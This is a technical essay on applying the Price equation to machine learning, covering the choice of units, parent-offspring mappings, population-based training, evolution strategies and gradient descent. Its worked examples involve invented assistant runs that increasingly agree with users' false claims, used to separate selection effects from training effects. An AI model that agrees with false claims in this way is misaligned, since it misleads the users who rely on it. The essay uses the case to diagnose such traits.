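# Units and parent-offspring mappings for the Price equation in machine learning

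## The Price equation and the choices it requires

The Price equation, named after George Price, is a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in the average value of a trait between two populations, usually a generation of parents and a generation of offspring. It divides the change into two parts, one from some parents leaving more offspring than others and the other from offspring differing from their own parents. The algebra does not require living things, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lists uses in epidemiology, ecology, cosmology and information theory.

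Developers of artificial intelligence also work with populations that change. They train several versions of a model, drop some, copy others and train the copies further. If the later versions flatter users more than the earlier ones did, the increase may have come from the choice of versions to keep, from the further training, or from both. The Price equation can measure each contribution once someone has decided what counts as a member of the population and which later members descend from which earlier ones. Biologists who study deer seldom have to argue about either decision, but both are open in machine learning.

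### Terms from machine learning

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple processing nodes joined in layers. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes. A training run, or run, is one such process and produces a single sequence of weights. Developers save copies of the weights during a run, called checkpoints, which they can test, return to or use as the starting point for new training.

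The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages a model goes through. Pre-training produces a base model by training on vast amounts of text, images or other data for weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher"; the student need not copy any of the teacher's weights.

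A prompt is the input that a user or a program submits to the model. The reply is a sampled output. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software draws one, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Deployment means putting a system into real-world use. The system usually includes more than a model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a combination of several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

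### Derivation from the definition of a mean

The parent population is the earlier of the two collections under comparison. It consists of units, the things that the analyst counts, and each unit has a number i. Let qᵢ be the share of the population that unit i makes up, so that all the shares add up to 1, and let zᵢ be its trait, the measured quantity of interest. The mean trait is then

z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ

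where Σ means adding up over all units.

The offspring population is the later collection. A parent-offspring mapping assigns each unit in it to a parent, and the offspring take over their parent's number. Let q′ᵢ be the share of the offspring population that descends from parent i, and z′ᵢ the average trait of those descendants. The later mean is

z̄′ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ

The fitness of a unit is its descendants' share divided by its own share, wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ. A unit whose descendants take up twice its own share has a fitness of 2, and a unit that is discarded, leaving no descendants, has a fitness of 0. The offspring shares add up to 1, so mean fitness is always Σ qᵢwᵢ = Σ q′ᵢ = 1. The difference in z between a unit and its descendants is Δzᵢ = z′ᵢ − zᵢ.

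The rest is substitution, and Gardner does it in a few lines. Replace q′ᵢ by qᵢwᵢ and z′ᵢ by zᵢ + Δzᵢ in the change of the mean:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Write E for an average over the parent population, with each unit weighted by its share. The last line becomes E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since E(w) = 1, multiplying E(z) by E(w) changes nothing, and E(wz) − E(w)E(z) is the standard definition of the covariance of w and z. Hence

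Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov(w, z) is the selection term. It is positive when units with higher trait values tend to leave more descendants. E(w Δz) is the within-unit term, which biologists call the transmission term. It is the average trait difference between units and their descendants, weighted by fitness.

### Four runs of one assistant

In an invented example, a developer has four runs of one assistant, A to D, which agree with a user's false claim in 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 of their answers. The developer discards A and B, makes two copies each of C and D, and trains all four copies further. Afterwards, C's descendants agree with false claims in 0.40 of answers and D's in 0.60.

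| Run | z before | Share before | Share after | Fitness w | z of descendants | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| B | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| C | 0.30 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The mean rises from 0.25 to 0.50. For the selection term, the average of w times z is (0 + 0 + 2 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.40)/4 = 0.35, and subtracting the old mean of 0.25 gives 0.10. For the within-unit term, the average of w times Δz is (2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20)/4 = 0.15. The two terms sum to the full rise of 0.25. Runs A and B have no Δz, but any value would be multiplied by their fitness of zero, so what further training might have done to them doesn't affect the result.

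The selection term is 0.10 because, if the further training had left agreement unchanged, the four copies would have averaged 0.35 instead of 0.50, and 0.35 is 0.10 above the starting point. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) explains the selection term in the same way, with a shopper in place of the developer. A grocer has three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the shopper takes the best, which raises the mean by 0.4. If the shopper also bruises every apple while choosing, lowering each one's quality by 0.05, the within-unit term is −0.05 and the net rise is 0.35. The two terms can have opposite signs, so a small total change may be the sum of two large terms.

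The selection term also equals the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example the variance is 0.0125 and the slope is 8, which again gives 0.10. The line fits badly and gives run A an impossible fitness of −0.2, but the product is still exact. Gardner uses this point to answer critics who think the equation assumes a linear relation between trait and fitness.

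Runs of a single recipe do differ in practice. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning also raised harmfulness substantially above the base model in every case. A developer who picked among those five models would therefore have had variation to select on, though much less than in the invented example.

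### An identity that predicts nothing

The derivation used only definitions and algebra, with no facts about organisms or models, so the equation holds for any numbers. Its critics have emphasized this. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner quotes, compared the equation to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation makes no predictions, but defends it as a definition of selection that lets people who disagree about selection find out whether they are talking about the same thing.

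Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, shows that the equation cannot forecast beyond the next mean by itself, because it calculates that mean from a covariance and an average difference but does not supply the next covariance. In the example, one cannot infer from the new mean of 0.50 which copies the developer will keep in the following round or what more training will do to them. Forecasting requires a model of the developer's choices and of the training.

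Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, distinguishes reasoning forward from rules to outcomes from reasoning backward, where the analyst knows both populations and the mapping between them and works out the fitnesses and trait changes. Backward reasoning is easier, and it suits a developer with good records who wants to explain a change that has already happened.

Even then, a realised covariance can be due to chance. Suppose the developer had chosen two of the four runs by drawing lots. There are six possible pairs, so the draw would pick C and D one time in six, and the selection term would then be the same 0.10. Gardner describes the usual remedy, which is to replace each unit's actual fitness with its expected fitness over all possible outcomes. Under a fair draw, every run has an expected fitness of 1, so the selection term is zero. Calculating expected fitness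 requires knowing how the developer chose, and a list of surviving checkpoints does not include that information.

### Price's wider theory of selection

The equation first appeared in *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), a two-page paper in *Nature*. Price called the paper a preliminary communication and applied the equation to the frequency of a gene. Frank recounts that two geneticists, Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967, had already found the covariance part. Price contributed the full equation, which is exact because it includes the change between parents and offspring. In 1972, a second paper, *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics*, extended the method to every kind of evolutionary change.

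Price (1970) includes an example that does not involve genes. If students' expectations of passing a course vary with their IQ, and the course leaves IQ unchanged, the covariance alone gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it. If IQ changes during the course, the longer equation is needed. The example has the same structure as the four runs, where failure to complete the course corresponds to discarding and teaching corresponds to further training.

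In "The Nature of Selection", published in 1995, two decades after his death, Price wrote that selection also operates in trial-and-error learning, the growth of crystals, the rise and fall of firms, and the testing of scientific hypotheses. He took as his model Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication, which depended on an earlier definition of information that left out the meaning of messages. He argued that a theory of selection likewise needed a definition of selection that was "physical rather than psychological" and left out preferences and decisions. Under that definition, the developer's reasons for dropping A and B do not affect the selection term. It is 0.10 whether the developer wanted an agreeable assistant, wanted high user ratings and got agreeableness along with them, or never measured agreement.

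The Price equation has rarely been applied directly to machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to derive a common formula for natural selection, gradient descent (the basic training method, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that improves performance) and Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent. The population is a set of alternative parameter vectors, each a complete list of a model's adjustable numbers. An ordinary training run has only one such vector at a time, so Frank covers that case by letting the population shrink towards a single point, where the slope of performance replaces a regression across units. The result describes the mathematical form of learning algorithms but does not settle which units to count when the question is how an assistant came to agree with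 false claims.

### What the analyst has to supply

Gardner finds four elements in every selection term. The unit of selection is whatever carries the number i, in the example a run. The arena of selection is the whole set of units being averaged over, here the developer's four starting runs. The character under selection is the trait z, the share of answers that agree with a false claim. The target of selection is the fitness w, here the change in a run's share of the population. "Target" in this sense does not refer to the developer's aim. Fitness has to be a ratio between two shares, so a high rating or a reward score is not a fitness. A rating affects fitness only through its effect on how many copies the developer makes.

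Choosing the arena takes as much care as choosing the unit. Suppose the developer had also begun a fifth run, which agreed with false claims in 0.75 of answers, and had discarded it along with A and B. The parent mean would then have been 0.35, equal to the average of C and D, so the selection term would have been zero. A developer who forgets one discarded run can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether selection mattered.

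Two further choices hardly come up in biology, because reproduction settles them. One is the mapping. A fawn's mother is the doe that bore it, whatever the fawn looks like, and Mann stresses that offspring count towards their ancestor even when they resemble some other member of the parent population. C's descendants, at 0.40, agree as often as D once did, but they belong to C because the developer copied C's weights. If the records were missing and an analyst assigned each later model to the earlier run with the nearest rate of agreement, all four would go to D. D's fitness would then be 4 and its Δz 0.10. The selection term would be 0.15 and the within-unit term 0.10, which reverses the original result with the same eight measurements. Both calculations satisfy the equation. As Frank wrote in 2012, the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be entirely arbitrary, so any argument for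 one mapping has to come from outside the algebra. Here the mapping is easy to justify because the copying can be traced. A mapping is harder to justify when a new model has learned from an old one's outputs.

The analyst must also choose when to count. Many animals breed in seasons, so a generation provides a natural interval, but a training run is a long series of small changes to the weights, and developers save checkpoints at whatever interval suits them. If the analyst first counts after A and B have gone, the parent population is C and D, its mean is 0.35, and the whole remaining rise of 0.15 is within-unit change. The timing of the second count matters too. Price's 1970 derivation assumed that the second population contains all the offspring of the first, and he warned that leaving some out can bring in selection among the offspring. Suppose the developer had trained five copies of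 D and deleted the three least agreeable before the second count. The two survivors, at 0.60, would produce the table above. Part of D's Δz of 0.20 would then come from choosing among models, but the equation would include it in the within-unit term.

The standard derivation also requires each offspring to have exactly one parent. Sexual reproduction seems to break this rule, but Gardner keeps to it by counting successful gametes (eggs and sperm), each of which comes from a single individual. Machine learning has no such easy substitute. When developers merge models by averaging their weights, the result has two or more parents. A distilled student may get its starting weights from one model and learn its behaviour from another. A model trained from scratch may enter the later population with no parent in the earlier one. Equations exist for offspring with several parents or none, but they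 require further choices.

The meaning of the within-unit term also depends on the unit. Frank pointed out in 1995 that one can apply the equation again inside that term to split the change within each unit into selection among its parts and change within those parts. Suppose the further training of C and D was reinforcement learning with ratings from users who like agreement. An analyst who counts runs puts all of its effect, 0.15, in the within-unit term. An analyst who counts answers may say that agreeing answers earned more reward and so became a larger share of what the models produce, which looks much like selection.

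The unit can be a training run or one of its checkpoints; a sampled output or the internal disposition behind it; a lineage of models connected by fine-tuning, merging or distillation; a prompt or an agent program built around a model; or a deployed product. The choice matters because developers usually do the calculation to find out whether an unwanted trait came from choosing among models or from training them, and the remedies differ. If most of the rise in agreement came from the choice of runs, the developer has reason to change the test that decides which runs are kept. If most of it came from training, a better test wouldn't remove the cause, and the developer would have to look at the data and the rewards.

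## Training runs and checkpoints as units

A complete set of weights is the easiest unit to count because it is a file with definite limits. Computers copy such files exactly, so a new copy gives every output the same probability as the original does. Δz is therefore zero at the moment of copying, and any difference arises later. In biology, by contrast, a fawn already differs from its mother at birth. Records of the copying also determine the parent-offspring mapping, as they did for runs A to D. Researchers in evolutionary computation have applied the Price equation to populations of this kind since the 1990s.

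### Price's equation in evolutionary computation

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one and builds the next population from those that scored well. It creates variation with operators such as mutation, which alters a candidate at random, and crossover, which combines parts of two candidates. A candidate can be a string of bits, a list of dimensions for an aircraft part or the weights of a neural network.

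One of the first people to bring the equation into this field was Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price’s Theorem*. Programmers had come to use "fitness" for a candidate's score, and Altenberg went back to the biological meaning, the candidate's actual contribution to the next generation. The paper's model assumes that each generation completely replaces the one before. Every offspring has two parents, and Altenberg compares it with the average of the pair. The resulting equation has three terms, because it splits the within-unit term. When each offspring has a single parent, the split is

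E(w Δz) = E(Δz) + Cov(w, Δz)

E(Δz) is the change that would occur if every unit left the same number of descendants. Cov(w, Δz) is positive when the units with the most descendants also have the descendants that change most. The developer of runs A to D could not calculate either quantity because they never trained A and B further.

Altenberg wanted to know when such an algorithm finds better solutions than random search. Suppose exactly one candidate scores well, all the others score equally badly, and the population already contains the good one. Selection will make that candidate more common, but most of its offspring will score badly after crossover, and the search gets no better at finding good candidates. Altenberg therefore chose a different trait, whether a candidate scores above some high threshold. The algorithm beats random search only if fitter parents tend to have more offspring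 above that threshold. Likewise, copying the best training run raises the population's mean score but cannot produce a run better than the best one already there.

Bassett, Potter and De Jong, in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price’s Equation* (2004), used a version with a separate term for each operator:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Σⱼ E(w Δⱼz)

Here Δⱼz is the average trait of a unit's descendants after operator j minus their average before it. A developer can divide the within-unit term by stage of training in the same way. Suppose the further training of C and D consisted of fine-tuning, which took them to 0.35 and 0.45, followed by reinforcement learning, which took them to 0.40 and 0.60. The within-unit term of 0.15 then divides into 0.05 for fine-tuning and 0.10 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might have added more or less than 0.10 if the models had not been fine-tuned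 first.

Bassett and colleagues took as their trait a candidate's score on a standard test problem with thirty variables and many misleading peaks. They ran the algorithm 100 times with each of two kinds of mutation. With mutations of a fixed typical size, the average effects of crossover and mutation were both close to zero, and selection seemed to account for all of the improvement. They then plotted how much each operator's effect varied from one child to another. Crossover's effects varied widely in the early generations, by about as much as selection was adding to the mean, while mutation's hardly varied. Crossover was producing some children much better than their parents and others much worse, and selection was keeping the better ones. Random seeds may play a similar part in training. They need not raise or lower a trait on average, but they create the differences between runs that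 a developer needs in order to select.

The mean can also stay steady because two processes cancel out. Bashir (2011), in *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization*, applied the extended equation to a simpler version of the same test problem. The program picked parents by tournament, comparing two candidates and letting the better one reproduce. The selection term stayed positive and the mutation term stayed negative for the whole run, even after the average score had levelled off.

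Bashir also noticed that a variation operator can affect the selection term. If crossover applies to only some parents, the parents may leave different numbers of offspring, and these differences can covary with the score. Similarly, if further training makes run A unstable and leaves nothing usable, A has a fitness of zero, and its disappearance counts as selection even though nobody chose to discard it.

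In a later thesis, Bassett argued that a single trait usually gives too little information to diagnose an evolutionary algorithm, and extended the method to several traits at once. This is relevant to a developer who selects runs for accuracy but worries about agreement with false claims. The selection term for agreement will be positive if the more accurate runs also tend to agree with false claims more often.

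### Parents that survive

Altenberg's model removes all parents before the next count, but many evolutionary algorithms let parents compete with their offspring for a place in the next population. Developers do something similar when they keep an old checkpoint alongside the runs that continue from it. The simplest treatment is to count a survivor as its own descendant, with a Δz of zero. Suppose the developer discards A and B, keeps C and D unchanged, and also trains one copy of each, and the copies reach 0.40 and 0.60. The offspring population is then 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.425. The selection term is still 0.10, because C and D each have two descendants, but the within-unit term falls from 0.15 to 0.075 because half of the descendants have not changed.

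In *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* (2005), Bassett, Potter and De Jong applied the equation to algorithms that choose which candidates survive instead of which ones reproduce. The Price equation describes averages, while people who run evolutionary algorithms usually care about the best candidates. The paper reported that applying the equation to survival selection automatically gives information about those candidates. This is probably because a count taken after selection includes only the children good enough to survive it, so the operator terms describe an operator's successes. That helps someone tuning a search, but it can mislead someone trying to separate selection from training, because the within-unit term then includes the choice among children, as it did in the earlier example of deleted copies of D.

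### Population-based training

Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training in 2017. Several copies of a network, called members, train at the same time with different settings, such as how large a step to take at each update. At intervals, the program compares their scores, replaces a weak member's weights with those of a stronger one, randomly changes some settings, and resumes training. Copying weights gives some sets of weights more descendants than others, which is selection, and the training between copying steps is within-unit change.

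Suppose the members are A to D, and all four train before any copying. The program then overwrites A's weights with D's and B's weights with C's.

| Member | z at start | z after training | z after copying | Source of its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | D |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | C |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | C |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | D |

If the analyst compares the first column of figures with the third and traces parentage through the weights, the selection term is again 0.10 and the within-unit term is 0.15. If the analyst instead measures the change after each step, the within-unit term is 0.10, because training raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.35, and the selection term is 0.15, because copying then raises it to 0.50.

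Altenberg's split explains the difference. Because all four members trained, E(Δz) can now be calculated, and it is 0.10. The remaining 0.05 is Cov(w, Δz), which arises because the program copied C and D, the members that training had changed most. Counting once per round puts that 0.05 in the within-unit term, while counting after each step puts it in the selection term. The three-part version, 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05, keeps it separate.

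A third answer can come from the logs. Training software often records results by member, so the log for "member A" continues after the program has replaced A's weights. An analyst who maps each member to itself gives each exactly one descendant, so the selection term is zero and the whole rise of 0.25 is within-unit change. Member A appears to have risen by 0.50, although its own training produced only 0.05 of that and copying produced the other 0.45. This mapping satisfies the equation, but it treats a position in the software as the unit. If the unit is a set of weights, the program discarded A's and copied D's.

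*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to the stages of language model training that follow pre-training. It compares populations of 8 and 16 members on Enigmata, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Within 66 hours, the best test accuracy was 80.96 per cent in the larger population and 79.36 per cent in the smaller. Over the full runs, the program replaced a member's weights 180 times in the larger population (about 11 times per member) and 82 times in the smaller (about 10 times per member). It also changed members' settings 388 times in the larger population and 204 times in the smaller.

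These counts show that selection happened often, but not how large the selection term was, since that also depends on how far apart the members were at each replacement. The accuracy figures are the highest that any member reached in a single evaluation, whereas the Price equation describes the population mean.

### Learning that is inherited and learning that is discarded

In population-based training, a copied member passes on everything it has learned. Other methods train each member only to measure its performance, then restore its starting weights. Frank calls the two arrangements heritable and nonheritable learning. Nonheritable learning resembles an animal's lifetime experience, which affects how many offspring the animal has but does not change the genes they receive.

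Frank illustrates how learning can help selection with a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each candidate is a string of 20 bits, and only one string succeeds. A random string has about one chance in a million of being right, and a near miss scores no better than a string with every bit wrong, so selection can't favour strings that are closer to the target. If each candidate can try random changes to its own bits for several rounds, a string that starts close to the target is more likely to find it, and so leaves more copies. The copies are of the original string, without the changes. Learning thus gives near misses an advantage, and selection can move the starting strings towards the target step by step.

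Model-agnostic meta-learning applies the same idea to a single set of starting weights. The program trains the weights briefly on a task, measures the result and discards the trained weights. It then adjusts the starting weights in the direction that would have improved that result.

An invented example shows where each kind of learning enters the equation. Runs P and Q start with accuracies of 0.20 and 0.40. After training, P reaches 0.70 and Q only 0.50, so the developer discards Q and makes two copies of P. P therefore has a fitness of 2, and Q has a fitness of 0.

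| What the copies inherit | Mean before | Mean after | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's trained weights | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| P's starting weights | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

The selection term is the same in both rows because training determined which run the developer kept. Training also enters the equation through Δz when the copies inherit the trained weights. If they inherit the starting weights instead, Δz is zero and training affects the equation only through w. Average starting accuracy then falls, even though the developer chose the run that learns better. P's copies will reach 0.70 again if its training can be repeated, so a developer who expects to retrain would do better to use accuracy after training as the trait.

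The same distinction applies to routine searches for good settings. A developer may try twenty learning rates in short runs, note the best one and begin the real run from scratch. The weights from the short runs leave no descendants, and only the recipe passes to the next stage. The recipe is therefore the unit of selection, even though the developer chose it by comparing sets of weights.

Some methods fall in between. Frank describes the look-ahead optimizer, which stores one set of weights, trains a copy for several steps, and then moves the stored set part of the way towards the trained copy. The stored set therefore inherits a fraction of what the copy learned.

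### One run and its saved checkpoints

Most training runs are done singly rather than as part of a population. Such a run holds one set of weights at a time, and each set has one successor, so every fitness is 1. The selection term depends on the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is zero when fitness is constant. If agreement with false claims rises from 0.10 to 0.40 during the run, the whole increase of 0.30 is therefore within-unit change. This holds whatever happened during training, even if rewards favoured agreement.

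The answer changes if the population consists of saved checkpoints. Suppose the developer saved four, with agreement rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and releases the last because users rated it highest. That checkpoint has a relative fitness of 4, and the others have 0. The released model is an exact copy of it, so the rise of 0.15 from the parent mean of 0.25 is entirely due to selection.

One calculation compares the start of training with its end, and the other compares everything the developer could have released with what the developer did release. In the checkpoint calculation, the parent mean also depends on how often the developer saved. Two more checkpoints near the end of the run, both at 0.40, would raise the parent mean to 0.30 and cut the selection term to 0.10 without changing the run or the released model. A developer can justify a parent population that includes only the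 checkpoints that were real candidates for release, but not one that includes every file on the disk.

People often select among checkpoints and among runs at the same time. Each accuracy figure in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* is the best that any member reached at any evaluation within the time limit, so keeping the model that produced it would mean selecting across both members and time.

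### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies start with a single set of weights and create a real population by making many slightly altered copies of it. The program scores each copy and moves the original weights towards the copies that did well. The method needs only the scores, so it works even where nobody can calculate a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights improves performance fastest. Tim Salimans and colleagues proposed a large-scale version in 2017 as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

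Let θ be the current weights, θᵢ an altered copy, Fᵢ its score and n the number of copies. The size of the alterations is σ, their standard deviation, and α sets the size of the step. A basic version of the update is

θ′ = θ + (α/σ²) (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ)

Suppose the alterations average zero, which the program can ensure by pairing each alteration with its opposite. The mean of the copies is then θ, and the average of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ) is the covariance of score and weights. Now define

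wᵢ = 1 + (α/σ²)(Fᵢ − F̄)

where F̄ is the mean score. These values average 1, as fitness must, and substituting them gives

θ′ − θ = Cov(w, θ)

The whole update has the form of a selection term. For example, suppose a model with one weight, θ = 1.0, has two altered copies with weights of 0.9 and 1.1, which score 2 and 4. If σ = 0.1 and α = 0.005, then α/σ² = 0.5 and the copies have fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. The new weight is (0.5 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 1.1)/2 = 1.05.

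If α is 0.02, the formula gives fitnesses of −1 and 3 and a new weight of 1.2. A unit cannot make up a negative share of the offspring population, so −1 is not a fitness. Selection also could not produce the new weight, because any mixture of the two copies would have an average between 0.9 and 1.1. Since wᵢ is negative for any copy that scores more than σ²/α below the mean, the update can be read as selection only when α is small enough that no copy scores that far below it.

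Small steps also raise the problem that none of the altered copies survives. The next population consists of new alterations of θ′, which is a blend of all the old copies. One can treat θ′ as the descendant of every copy, weighted by w. In the example, the copy at 0.9 then has a Δθ of 0.15 and the copy at 1.1 has a Δθ of −0.05, and their fitness-weighted average is zero. Selection therefore still accounts for the whole update, at least when the trait is the weight itself.

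Behaviour need not be a linear function of the weights. If the trait were the square of the weight, the two copies would have a mean trait of 1.01 and θ′ would have a trait of 1.1025. The selection term would be 0.10, and the within-unit term would be −0.0075 because the blend's trait differs from the weighted average of the traits of the models that went into it.

### Gradient descent as selection

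Gradient descent makes no altered copies, yet several writers have described it in the terms of the Price equation. Frank's version is the most general. His force-metric-bias law gives the change in a list of parameters as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of fitness against each parameter. The metric M is the covariance matrix of the parameters across the population, so Mf is the selection term, written as a variance multiplied by a slope. The bias b is the within-unit term, and ξ is random noise with a mean of zero.

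To cover ordinary training runs, Frank shrinks the population to a single point and replaces the covariance matrix with another matrix that sets how far the weights move in each direction. Basic gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. Newton's method takes shorter steps where the slope changes quickly. Adam adjusts its steps using past gradients and adds momentum, a tendency to continue in the direction of earlier steps. Frank includes momentum in the term b. He justifies using a single point by arguing that M, f and the other terms are enough to calculate the update without knowing the shares of the different variants.

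*Price’s equation for neural networks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with a shorter derivation. It starts from a simplified equation in which a trait changes at a rate equal to its genetic covariance with fitness. For a network under gradient descent, the post replaces that covariance with a product of gradients, which is the effect of a small change in each weight on the trait times its effect on performance, summed over all the weights. If a network has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the trait and (3, −1) for performance, the sum is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so a small step of size 0.01 raises the trait by about 0.05.

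The formula gives a reason why training may be slow to strengthen rare behaviours. A commenter on the post works through the case of an agent with two actions and a single weight, where p is the probability of one action. The product of p's gradient with itself, which serves as the variance, is p²(1 − p)², so it is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. The post notes that its derivation idealises training, for example by assuming that each step uses the exact gradient.

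If a program made many copies of a model's weights and gave each copy a small random change, with variance σ² in every direction, the covariance of trait and score across the copies would be approximately σ² times the product of the gradients of trait and score. An evolution strategy makes such copies and measures this kind of covariance across them. Gradient descent gets the same local information by calculus from one set of weights, without making the copies.

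The imaginary population also has variation that a real one may lack. Suppose every copy in a real population had the same value for the second weight in the example. Selection could then change only the first weight, whatever the second weight's effect on performance, and the trait would rise by 0.06. Gradient descent changes both weights and raises the trait by 0.05. Frank acknowledges that in a population M comes from the variants that happen to exist, whereas the designer of an algorithm can choose it.

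The two approaches therefore classify the same gradient step differently. With runs as units, the step is within-unit change, because one set of weights has one successor and w is 1. In Frank's law, the step belongs to Mf, which he derived from the selection term. His argument that the shares can be ignored shows that M and f are enough to calculate the update, but it does not resolve this difference. Many different populations would give the same M and f, and the same values can arise without any population, so one cannot infer from the update that anything was selected.

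Selection and gradient descent are different processes even when they take the same path. A program could repeatedly make two slightly altered copies of a set of weights and tend to keep the better one. If the alterations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, the weights move on average along the gradient. But at each step the kept copy has a fitness of 2 and the other has a fitness of 0, and a developer could have kept the other copy instead, whereas an ordinary gradient step produces no rejected copy.

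Counting actual descendants is therefore the better way for a developer to tell whether an unwanted trait came from choosing among models or from training them. It puts the whole effect of an ordinary training run in the within-unit term. A reinforcement-learning step may still involve a real population, though of outputs rather than models, since it often starts with several sampled outputs that earn different rewards.

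## Sampled outputs and internal dispositions as units

The main argument for treating outputs as units is that reinforcement learning compares outputs and assigns rewards to them. A program that checks an answer to a mathematics problem, or a user who rates a reply, evaluates only the text, so two models with different weights earn the same reward for the same text. The trait can also be measured directly on each output. If the trait is agreement with false claims, z is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that does not, and a run's rate of agreement is the average of z over its answers.

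### Behaviour as a unit in animal learning

Psychologists faced this choice of unit long before language models existed. In operant learning, an animal does more of what has brought it food and less of what has not. B. F. Skinner argued in 1981 that operant learning and natural selection are both forms of "selection by consequences". Baum (2017), in *Selection by consequences, behavioral evolution, and the price equation*, expressed this idea with the Price equation. The parent population is an animal's behaviour in one set of trials, and the offspring population is its behaviour in a later set. Baum regards the equation as an analytical tool that might replace the law of effect, the older principle that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent.

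It is hard to say what the offspring of a behaviour is. A pigeon's pecks do not produce further pecks the way a doe produces fawns. In *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, Borgstede (2023) writes that it is far from clear what the two populations should contain in operant learning, or how to link each later member to exactly one earlier member. He offers a version of the equation in which parentage comes in degrees. In *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, Borgstede (2021) also argues that it makes little sense to assign fitness to a single episode of behaviour, because fitness measures an individual's contribution to the future population.

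Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, therefore kept the animal as the main unit. Their model applies the Price equation to a population of animals and then again inside the within-unit term, to the episodes of each animal's behaviour. Because episodes have no fitness of their own, the model substitutes something that predicts the animal's fitness, such as food. For one animal, the result is

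Δb = β Cov(b, p) + δ

where b is the amount of a behaviour in an episode, p is the food obtained, β is the gain in expected fitness per unit of food, and δ covers every other influence. Borgstede and Luque (2021), in *The Covariance Based Law of Effect*, argue that this is a fundamental principle of behaviour.

Borgstede and Anselme (2024), in *Model-Based Estimates for Operant Selection*, applied it to nine pigeons. Each pigeon searched a board with 60 covered holes. The 30 holes in one half each held a grain, and coloured signs showed which half had the food. Between the first day and the fourth, the pigeons' average share of time in the food half fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The estimated effect of selection was +0.38, so other influences must have contributed −0.42. As a baseline for the estimate, they calculated how much time each pigeon would have needed in the food half on day 4 to find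 food at its day 1 rate. One bird, which had begun to peck faster, needed only 0.44 of its time but spent 0.79, and they attributed the difference of 0.35 to selection. A pigeon that pecked faster without changing where it spent its time would also get a higher estimate, so the result depends heavily on the baseline.

Part of the difficulty disappears for language models, because anyone with access to the weights can calculate the exact probability of a given reply before and after training. These probabilities serve as the reply's shares in the earlier and later populations, and dividing the later share by the earlier one gives w. The mapping assigns descent by likeness, linking each reply in the later population to the identical reply in the earlier one. Descent by likeness reversed the result for runs A to D, even though records showed whose weights the developer had copied. Outputs have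 no such records, because nobody copies a reply from one model into the next. The best support for the mapping is that rewarding a reply usually makes the same reply more likely.

### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

Developers often want a model to earn more reward without moving far from its starting point, the reference model. They can subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the two models diverge. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the reference model's probability of output y, q′(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

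J = Σ q′(y) r(y) − β Σ q′(y) log(q′(y)/q(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best possible q′, define

q\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(q\*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives

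J = β log Z − β Σ q′(y) log(q′(y)/q\*(y))

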